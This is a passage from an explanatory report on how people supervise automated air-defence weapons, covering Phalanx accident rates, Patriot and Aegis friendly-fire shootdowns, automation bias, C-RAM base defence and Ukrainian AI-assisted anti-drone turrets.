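No navy appears to publish Phalanx's hours of operation, and estimates that rely on them vary greatly depending on which plausible figure is used. A fleet of 300 mounts, about as many as the US Navy had in Apte's 2004 study, would accumulate 12,000 mount-years of service over 40 years.

| Assumed time in automatic mode | Total hours | Rate with two wrong engagements |
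|---|---|---|
| 1 hour per mount per year | 12,000 | 1 in 6,000 hours |
| 100 hours per mount per year | 1,200,000 | 1 in 600,000 hours |

Both assumptions are invented, but either could be roughly right. The first would be close to the practice of crews who keep the gun in manual or standby except in an emergency, as the Stark's captain did.

Even with the exact hours, the accident rate would still be very uncertain, because the record contains only two accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, two accidents are compatible with a true average of between about 0.24 and 7.2 over the same period (the 95 percent confidence interval for a Poisson count). The highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest.

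The rate also depends on what is near the ship. In an empty ocean, the gun has almost nothing to shoot at by mistake, but beside a carrier that is landing aircraft, it may be exposed to dozens of friendly jets in an hour. If a fleet used automatic mode only in empty waters, its excellent record would be little evidence of safety near a carrier. A better denominator would be the number of friendly or harmless contacts that came within reach while the gun was free to fire, but that number isn't public either.

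The number of accidents is also uncertain. The mode of the El Paso's gun is inferred, the Jarrett's gun may have been faulty, and some would add the Yūgiri if her officer turned out to have released the gun to automatic. More than 20 navies have used Phalanx, and not all of them publish their accidents.

Finally, a fair assessment of automatic mode would compare its error rate with the rate of wrong shots in manual mode and the rate at which guns in manual or standby fail to stop real missiles, as the Stark's gun did. People also shoot down friendly aircraft with weapons they fire themselves. In November 1995, seven months before the Yūgiri accident, a Japanese F-15 shot down another F-15 with a Sidewinder missile during an exercise, according to The War Zone.

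The US Navy may have some of the missing numbers, because the control stations on newer mounts reportedly store data from every engagement. But a log of engagements doesn't include the time when the gun was in automatic mode and correctly held its fire, which is most of the denominator of an error rate.

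## Why do human supervisors miss the errors of automated air defences?

Too little has been published about Phalanx to show how well people supervise an automated weapon, but investigators have published much more about two longer-range American missile systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Their operators usually have more time than a Phalanx operator and know more about each contact. They have still shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, in some cases because they believed incorrect information from the computer and in one because they misread accurate information.

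### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two operators sit side by side. Its computer tracks each contact and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how crews operate the Patriot missile system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, which corresponds to manual mode on Phalanx, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, but they can't stop a Phalanx round once it has been fired.

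Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there during a nuclear attack, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He also objects that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the computer does.

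When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to be involved in each step. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft but no losses, and he thinks the Army was complacent after the war. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

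### The Tornado: a minute to decide

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

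The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to fit the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could challenge aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and the board doesn't appear to have established that it could.

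The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked wider information about whose aircraft were flying where.

This crew overlooked nothing on the screen, checked the contact and followed their rules of engagement, but they had no information that contradicted the computer. They had more than twice as long as the 24 seconds or so that a Phalanx operator might get at best. More time would have helped only if they had used it to get that information or had simply waited. The board believed that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the contact had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust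 the system.

US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary doesn't name Patriot's mode, but it describes the crew deciding to launch, which fits semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed engaging a misidentified contact. So having a human in the loop was probably not enough to save the Tornado.

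### The F/A-18: an order with an unexpected effect

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. One battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and then a second battery, closer to the front, reported one heading for its own position. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. The director had forgotten, or didn't know, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. A launcher fired as soon as it was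 ready, killing one of the F/A-18 pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Standby was a sensible safeguard, but it meant that an ordinary preparatory order had the effect of a command to fire. An operator supervising an automatic weapon has to remember how all its settings interact, and this combination had been introduced only days earlier.

US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command said the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false missile track and that the interceptor, with no missile to hit, homed in on the jet. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation based partly on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's point that the order to ready the launchers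 set off an automated launch. Riggs also reports that the battalion's data recorders weren't working, so nobody can reconstruct the engagement with certainty.

In both versions, the operators seemed to have confirmation. Central Command found that the matching reports made people at the two batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But reports from two radars are good confirmation only if the radars don't make the same mistake for the same reason. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks.

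Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in 1,000 observations. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one only once in a million observations. But if interference between the radars causes the errors, and the second radar shows a false missile half the time that the first does, both will show one once in 2,000 observations. In this invented example, the shared fault makes false agreement 500 times more common than someone who assumed independent errors would expect.

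Other operators did catch the error. A battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18, White's companion, change to a missile symbol on its screen. According to Riggs's sources, its officers had orders to launch but had more time, and they held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed these contacts were friendly aircraft.

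If those accounts are right, people with much the same equipment and training could reject a false target when they had time to check it or a reason to doubt it. Before the invasion, the Army had given them little reason to doubt the targets their systems reported. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that a battery in Jordan had already experienced false missile tracks, but that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

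### What the 18 percent figure means

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the Army laboratory's review of the system, reports that 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the 2003 war were friendly fire. American units carried out only eleven engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 percent

The figure would have been 10 percent with one fewer friendly aircraft and 25 percent with one more. If the engagements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 52 percent. Ding gives 25 percent, or three incidents in 12 engagements, because he includes a case in which Patriot was the target of friendly fire, when an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

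The percentage also depends on how many enemy missiles there were to shoot at. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war, or more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights:

41,000 ÷ 2 = 20,500

If Patriot had engaged 900 enemy missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly aircraft, friendly fire would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements. The board similarly said that the system's largely automatic design suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

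Neither calculation gives the computer's error rate, because some flights went nowhere near a Patriot battery while others passed several. Riggs also reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, very few of which led to a launch. Operators presumably dismissed many of them, so an explanation of why supervisors miss errors also has to account for the errors they caught.

### Hawley's explanation

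Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre in 2004, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That year he asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment.

Hawley blames the missed errors on "undisciplined automation", which means automating tasks without enough thought for the people who will have to work with the result. Designers automated whatever the computer could do and left the rest to the operators. Nobody paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

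Once an air defence system is automated, its human supervisors mostly watch it. People find it hard to stay alert for hours when nothing unusual happens, and they have less and less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what the computer has been doing, so they are slower to step in than someone who was already in control. Over months and years, they also lose skills they no longer practise.

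*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in supervising automated air defences. Designers automate a decision because they think the computer will make it better than a person, but then keep a person there to overrule the computer when it is wrong. That person must judge the computer's decisions correctly under the same pressure.

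More training is the obvious remedy, but the Army cut back on it after 1991 and put less experienced people in Patriot crews. The 2003 crews had practised routines rather than difficult judgements. The Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified contacts, but the crews' training did not cover this.

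Hawley and colleagues say that a person has "positive human control" only if they consciously decide whether to shoot. A person who presses the button because the computer recommends it doesn't meet that definition. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

Hawley had made most of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper about automation in air defence, so it does not rest on hindsight alone. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

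His evidence is stronger on trust than on attention. Operators promptly noticed both the Tornado and the F/A-18, and they believed the computer's classification of them. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues describe two common forms of it: following a machine's incorrect directions, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Greater vigilance might help an operator notice a threat that the machine has missed, but an attentive operator can still believe a false alert.

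After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added incidents like those in the war to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still not much longer, that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### USS Vincennes: the computer was right

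On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark with two missiles the year before.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly showed the airliner climbing, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, roughly four times as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

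The Navy's investigators and Congress blamed human error under stress. They suggested that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted what they saw to match. Ding describes two other possible explanations that have more to do with the display.

One possible reason the Vincennes crew thought the airliner was descending is that Aegis reused its track number. The airliner was first number 4474, but another American ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131, and Aegis apparently switched to that number automatically. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked for the height of 4474 would have been given the correct height of the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

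The other possibility is that crew members misread the contact's distance, which was falling, as its height. Aegis did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare heights from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of climb or descent.

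Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of people failing to trust a machine that was right. The example fits if the crew saw the correct height and disregarded it. It fits less well if they asked about track 4474 and believed the reply, because they would then have trusted the computer without realising that its answer was about another aircraft. The public evidence doesn't settle which happened. In either case, the correct data in the computer didn't prevent the shootdown, because the people making the decision didn't take it in.

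### USS Gettysburg: everyone assumed that the safeguards worked

The Navy's inquiry into the cruiser USS Gettysburg, published in December 2025, describes a failure that partly resembles both the Patriot losses and the Vincennes. Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. She shot one down, and its crew ejected. The second missile narrowly missed.

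The Houthis had attacked the strike group with drones and missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of friendly, and the crew later mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing intermittently for weeks. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both were working.

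The War Zone reports that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working so, much like the Patriot crew who challenged the Tornado, they had no reason to discount a missing reply. Navy officials later found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and said they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The ship's officers had not taken part in planning that day's air strikes. Just before the engagement, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

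The inquiry held the captain responsible. It found that he had poor awareness of the situation, that his team couldn't help him regain it, and that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. As on the Vincennes, a person made the decision to shoot, although faulty equipment had affected what he knew.

Stopping the attack was just as hard. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A prompt order might have prevented the second launch. According to The War Zone, the ship's crew also ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

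### Does it matter how the Army and Navy supervise?

Patriot and Aegis crews have similar choices. The table uses Kahn and colleagues' comparison. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor.

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each contact | Manual identification | Manual identification |
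| The computer identifies contacts | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and trained crews to trust it. But on the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that identification friend or foe (IFF) may not be working properly.

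Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build in a bias towards the machine or towards the human, and that neither removes the risk. This seems right, but their comparison can't show which approach is safer. They compare two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 with one Aegis shootdown in 1988, in different wars and against different threats, and don't count how often either system handled a friendly or civilian aircraft correctly. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that accident rather than the training the crew had received.

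Scepticism about IFF does not necessarily make a crew more cautious, either. The same manual says that crews must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct reply. A crew that followed this instruction would have been no more likely than the Patriot crew to spare a Tornado with a broken IFF.

### Ding's explanation: the software came first

Ding traces the accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software, and thinks most accounts start too late, with the crew. In a waterfall process, officials settle the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the system, and its future users test it near the end. By then, major changes are expensive, so known problems often remain.

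Jaffe told Ding that RCA would send the Navy a specification for Aegis, and the two sides would then meet once, for a few hours. Auditors found that tests of Aegis were unrealistic, and that crews could often guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. Patriot's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system had performed poorly in training exercises long before 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix.

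This conflicts with Hawley's account less than it seems to. Hawley told Ding in an interview that the Army's purchasing process was the main obstacle to a safer Patriot, and his phrase "undisciplined automation" is a criticism of design. The two accounts differ more over what would help. If poor training caused the Patriot losses, better crews could have prevented them with the same software, but if the software made errors almost inevitable, even excellent crews would eventually have failed.

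The Tornado shootdown partly supports both views. The overly broad missile criteria were part of the software, but narrowing them for Iraq would not have required a new system. The missing Mode 1 codes and communications equipment had little to do with how Raytheon wrote the software.

Three of Ding's four cases are accidents involving systems developed through a waterfall process. They can't show that the process makes accidents more likely, because the Pentagon bought most of its software that way, including software that caused no known accidents. In the fourth case, which went better, the Air Force developed software in close contact with its users and relied on it during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But that software planned flights and didn't fire weapons, so it is a weak comparison.

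### Has automation lowered the standard of human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts argue from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that decades of automation have gradually reduced the operator's part in individual decisions to use force. They say militaries came to treat this smaller role as normal without openly debating it, and that the practice set a low standard for acceptable control over newer weapons. For control to be meaningful, they say, operators must understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the computer's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked at least the necessary knowledge of the situation.

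Patriot's history supports part of this argument. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode but later made it the default. Hawley says officials often considered the requirement for human control met if there was a "warm body" at the console. But after 2003, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, and the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire even in self-defence.

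The wider claim about 28 systems is harder to check because public material has limits, as Watts himself told the British Parliament. It can show that a weapon has an automatic mode, but it rarely shows how often crews use that mode or how carefully they check the weapon's targets.

Another objection is that more human control can make people less safe. A person may not have time to decide before a fast missile hits, and may make a worse decision than the computer, as on the Vincennes. In 2003, Patriot's computer was badly wrong about two aircraft, but the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, because people checking each target would be overwhelmed.

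Whether a human check helps depends partly on how likely the operator is to see a false target rather than a real missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator rejects 80 percent of false targets but also 5 percent of real missiles.

| What the computer presents | Friendly aircraft saved | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles and 2 friendly aircraft, as in Iraq | 1.6 | 0.45 |
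| 99 missiles and 1 friendly aircraft | 0.8 | about 5 |

The same operator is probably worth having in the first situation but may do more harm than good in the second, especially if a single missile could kill many people. A rule that a human must always approve firing, or never needs to, would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Bode and Watts could accept the arithmetic and still object, because their concern is whether a person really makes the decision to use force, and a machine can be accurate even when no one does. They could add that people often perform badly because designers gave them poor displays, little information and no practice, in which case better conditions might improve the 80 percent. The objection about safety is much stronger against adding an approval button and changing nothing else than against giving operators a working IFF system, a link to headquarters and training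 with false targets.

A human check can be too slow to stop a missile. After the F/A-18 was shot down, Patriot crews could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force, which Hawley says often takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is on its way. The crews launched nothing more during that phase of the war, but luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

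## What changes when the gun is used on land and against drones?

In 2004, insurgents in Iraq were firing mortars and rockets into American bases. In June, the coalition's military command sent the Pentagon an urgent request for a defence, and NavWeaps reports that the Army's chief of staff, General Peter Schoomaker, also asked for one that year. The Army turned to the Navy's Phalanx, which already carried its own radars and computer and could hit small, fast objects. On land, the gun sits on a trailer with two generators.

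The gun is one part of a larger system called C-RAM. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office for fiscal year 2006, covers the system's first two years. The warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005 and the gun in May, less than a year after the request. By the time of the report, seven bases had the warning equipment but only one had the gun. The testing office called the system very effective at reducing casualties, though it gave no figures. Because only one base had the gun, much of the benefit probably came from warnings that gave people time to take cover.

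### From radar to alarm to gun

On land, the gun's own radars get help from a network of others, which the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, describes. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. Radars around the base detect the incoming round. One of them, the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, looks in every direction out to about 7.5 kilometres and predicts where the round came from and where it will land.
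2. A command system compares the reports from the different radars and alerts both the gun and the warning system.
3. Alarms and lights warn the people near the predicted point of impact.
4. The gun's own radar finds the round and starts tracking it only if it threatens the protected area.
5. The gun fires.

The alarm normally sounds only in the part of the base in danger. This presumably lets everyone else keep working and makes them less likely to ignore later alarms.

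The network also supports an attack on whoever fired the round. NavWeaps describes C-RAM sending a Hunter drone with guided weapons to the launch point. This is a very different decision from shooting down a shell, because civilians may be at the launch point. The Army manual recommends placing a C-RAM leader in the operations centre where commanders decide on such strikes, to help identify the target and clear the attack quickly.

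### Does a person have to approve the shot?

Public sources don't settle whether the gun needs human approval to fire when used on land. The Army manual says the gun's radar has "autonomous target detection and engagement", which suggests that the gun can fire without approval. It also says a platoon leader can contact the base commander for "engagement authorization", but the surrounding text is mostly about returning fire at the launch point, so this may not apply to the gun. In short-range air defence generally, the leaders of small teams decide on the spot whether to engage, within the rules of engagement and standing orders on how freely they may fire.

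Meador (2020), in *5-5th ADA Soldiers certify joint C-RAM training*, describes a command post, called an engagement operations cell, with a crew of one officer, one sergeant or corporal, and two junior soldiers. Before a battalion deployed, contractors fired real rockets and mortar rounds for its crews to practise on, and trainers checked off more than 300 soldiers by name. People supervise the system closely, but the article doesn't explain which of them, if any, gives the command to fire.

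There is probably enough time for someone to do so. Take a mortar shell fired at 45 degrees from 4 kilometres away and heading for the gun. Ignoring air resistance:

launch speed = √(4,000 × 9.8) ≈ 198 metres a second

flight time = √2 × 198 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 29 seconds

The shell comes within 2,000 metres of the gun about 12 seconds before it lands. The gun's rounds need 3.69 seconds to travel that far, so the first useful shot comes about 16 seconds before impact, or 12 to 13 seconds after launch. If the radars take 5 seconds to detect the shell and predict its path, an operator has 7 or 8 seconds to approve the shot without losing any of the gun's range. A shell fired from closer would leave less time.

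The operator has little time, but hardly needs to check that the object is a shell. Checking whether a friendly helicopter or drone is in the line of fire is more useful, and an operator who has been watching the air traffic may know that before the attack starts.

### Keeping friendly aircraft clear

The testing office wrote that C-RAM should let commanders destroy incoming rounds without hitting friendly aircraft. To do this, it combines the air and ground pictures on one display. The gun's unit also has Sentinel radars, which can send IFF challenges and so give the crew identity information that the shipboard gun reportedly lacks.

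The Army manual requires short-range air defence crews to identify any aircraft by eye before engaging it. This rule protects an aircraft that someone has mistaken for a target, but it does less for a helicopter that flies between the gun and an incoming shell, since nobody has chosen to engage the helicopter. To protect it, the crew has to keep aircraft out of the area or hold fire while they pass. Public accounts don't describe how crews do this, or whether the system automatically stops the gun for a friendly aircraft in the way.

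Stopping a burst halfway would help only partly. An average engagement uses about 300 rounds, according to MDAA, an American group that campaigns for missile defence. That is four seconds of fire, so the gun would fire half the rounds before an operator who needed two seconds to react could stop it.

### Rounds that destroy themselves

Most of those 300 rounds miss, even when the gun destroys the shell. At sea, they usually fall into the water. Around a base in Iraq, they could fall on soldiers or on the neighbouring town, and a solid Phalanx round can travel 5,500 metres.

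The Army therefore replaced the Navy's solid tungsten penetrators with explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight. NavWeaps lists two, the M246 and the M940. When the tracer in the base of the round burns out, it sets off the explosive. The M940 is effective against mortar shells out to 2,000 metres and reportedly destroys itself at about 2,300, so it breaks into small fragments long before reaching a town 4 kilometres away.

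Fragments still fall, and some rounds may fail to explode in the air. If one in 100 failed (an invented figure), each engagement would drop three explosive rounds somewhere beyond the base. Each could be more dangerous than the solid round it replaced, because it might explode when it lands or when someone picks it up. A round fired at a low angle could also hit a building or hillside before the tracer burns down. If the gun damages a mortar shell without setting it off, the shell may still land on the base.

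Self-destructing rounds reduce the harm from a burst whether or not the gun has picked the right target. They also limit the harm from shots fired before a hold-fire order takes effect.

### A shell is easy to define

Once a mortar shell has left the tube, only gravity and air resistance affect its path. After 3 seconds, it is about 44 metres below the straight line on which it started:

½ × 9.8 × 3² ≈ 44 metres

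A shell follows an arc that starts and ends at the ground, and a computer can calculate both points after a few seconds of tracking. No normal flight by a friendly aircraft would match that path. An aircraft in level flight doesn't drop, and although the planes used to train astronauts follow a similar arc for about 20 seconds, they start it at high altitude and pull out well above the ground.

The rule can also be much stricter than the one at sea, because an ordinary shell can't turn. The gun can safely ignore a shell that the computer predicts will land well outside the base, and the Army manual limits intercepts to rounds with a predicted impact inside the protected area. This also excludes friendly shells fired outwards from the base, although they follow the same kind of arc. The rule would work less well for guided shells, which can steer.

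### A small drone is not

| | Mortar shell in the example | Small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Path | A fixed arc | Can hover, circle or turn back |
| Speed | Roughly 140 to 200 metres a second | From 0 to about 20 metres a second |
| Where it will end up | Predictable within seconds | Depends on its pilot or program |
| What else moves like it | Friendly shells, which land elsewhere | Birds and friendly drones |

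The Army manual describes drones as small and elusive, usually flying low and sometimes circling their target just out of range. A circling drone would fail a test that accepts only approaching contacts, even while it filmed the base for enemy gunners. It would also be too slow to pass a speed test meant for missiles, and a minimum speed low enough to include it, say 10 metres a second, would also include many birds.

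When Meador visited in 2020, the C-RAM guns had just received new software, and a test team was studying how well they engaged drones. Each crew got two scenarios and two chances at a live engagement, as an introduction to engaging drones rather than a certification. One practice target was a Phantom 4, a camera drone that anyone could buy in a shop.

Enemy forces, friendly units and local civilian photographers can all fly a Phantom 4 drone. A good enough camera could distinguish the drone from a bird, but it couldn't show who is flying it. To find that out, the crew needs other information, such as a list of friendly flights or a radio signal from the drone.

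### Turrets that recognise pictures

Ukraine has had a strong reason to automate anti-drone guns. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at it in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day, according to *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, from UNITED24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government. The article compares the new Sky Sentinel turret with Phalanx. Sky Sentinel costs about $150,000 and uses a heavy machine gun, usually the 12.7-millimetre M2 Browning.

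A radar first gives Sky Sentinel's turret a rough direction. A camera then finds the target, and software tracks it, calculates its speed and path, allows for the air's effect on the bullets, and aims ahead of it. The software also has to distinguish a bird from a Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia uses most. Phalanx's fixed rules can't do this, because they don't use the shape of an object. Image recognition normally relies on machine learning from many labelled pictures, but Sky Sentinel's developers don't appear to have published their training data or any error rates.

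Those rates would matter a lot because there are many more birds than drones. Suppose a recogniser correctly flags 99 percent of drones and wrongly flags 1 percent of birds. On a night with 20 drones and 2,000 birds in view, it would flag about 20 of each, so about half of what it flagged would be birds. The radar may filter out many of the birds before the camera picks them up. A person looking at the picture could probably reject most of the rest, given enough time.

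### Who fires the turret?

Accounts of the operator's part differ:

- In May 2025, UNITED24 Media wrote that Sky Sentinel detects, tracks and fires "All on its own."
- ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»*, based on that article, repeated the claim but added that a person must authorise firing.
- Фокус's *Турелі для протидії дронам РФ*, from April 2026, cites a report that the operator only confirms the order to fire, perhaps from hundreds of kilometres away.
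- In October 2026, UNITED24 Media wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system".

The best evidence is a BBC News Ukraine report, reprinted by Інше ТВ as *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), for which journalists visited the turrets and their underground command post in Kyiv. Carmine Sky, the private company that runs the turrets, first told them that the turret was fully robotic and needed no operator, then said that an operator controlled it from the command post. The report describes a person confirming the shot with one button, but also operators using game controllers to aim the turret at a target on the screen and fire.

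So a person probably gives the command to fire, at least in Kyiv. The turret may also have a fully automatic mode, which would explain the other accounts, but no public document lists its modes.

A second Ukrainian turret, from the state-backed technology programme Brave1, works in a similar way. Censor.NET's *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use* reports a 2026 statement about it by the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. The turret finds and tracks drones by itself, and the operator confirms with one press of a button. More than ten units were using it. According to Fedorov, it can destroy drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. Ukraine has also put a remotely controlled gun with AI tracking, the Khyzhak, on a helicopter, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds*.

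How useful an operator's confirmation is depends on how much time the operator has. Carmine Sky puts Sky Sentinel's effective range at 2 kilometres, or 500 metres in fog. UNITED24 Media gives target speeds of 200 to 800 kilometres an hour.

| Target's speed | Time to fly 2,000 m | Time to fly 500 m, in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km/h | 36 s | 9 s |
| 400 km/h | 18 s | 4.5 s |
| 800 km/h | 9 s | 2.3 s |

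An operator can study the picture of a slow drone on a clear day, but when the drone is fast and there is fog, the operator barely has time to press the button. The operator then has to trust the software, much as a Phalanx operator in manual mode does.

Civil airliners have stayed out of Ukrainian airspace since 2022, so the turrets are unlikely to have one in range. Friendly interceptor drones are a more likely problem, because they chase the same targets. The public accounts don't explain how a turret or its operator avoids hitting them.

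### What independent evidence is there?

Very little changes when the gun is used on land and against drones. Ukraine's Air Force, which uses the automatic gun turrets but doesn't make them, has confirmed that they shot down jet-powered drones. Its spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, also said that artificial intelligence (AI) had "eliminated human error", according to the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. AI may well have removed the errors people make when aiming by hand, but the software can still misjudge a target and a person can still confirm the wrong one.

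Фокус reports that Sky Sentinel is 85 percent effective but doesn't explain how this was measured. The figure could be the share of drones hit among those the turrets fired at, or among all those that came within range, which would be much more impressive. The claims about recognising birds come from the developers. Carmine Sky's staff told the visiting journalists that hits beyond 2 kilometres were a matter of luck. The U.S. Army's summary, *Sky Sentinel* (2026), also lists short range and bad weather as weaknesses, but still recommends that the Army adopt similar low-cost guns.

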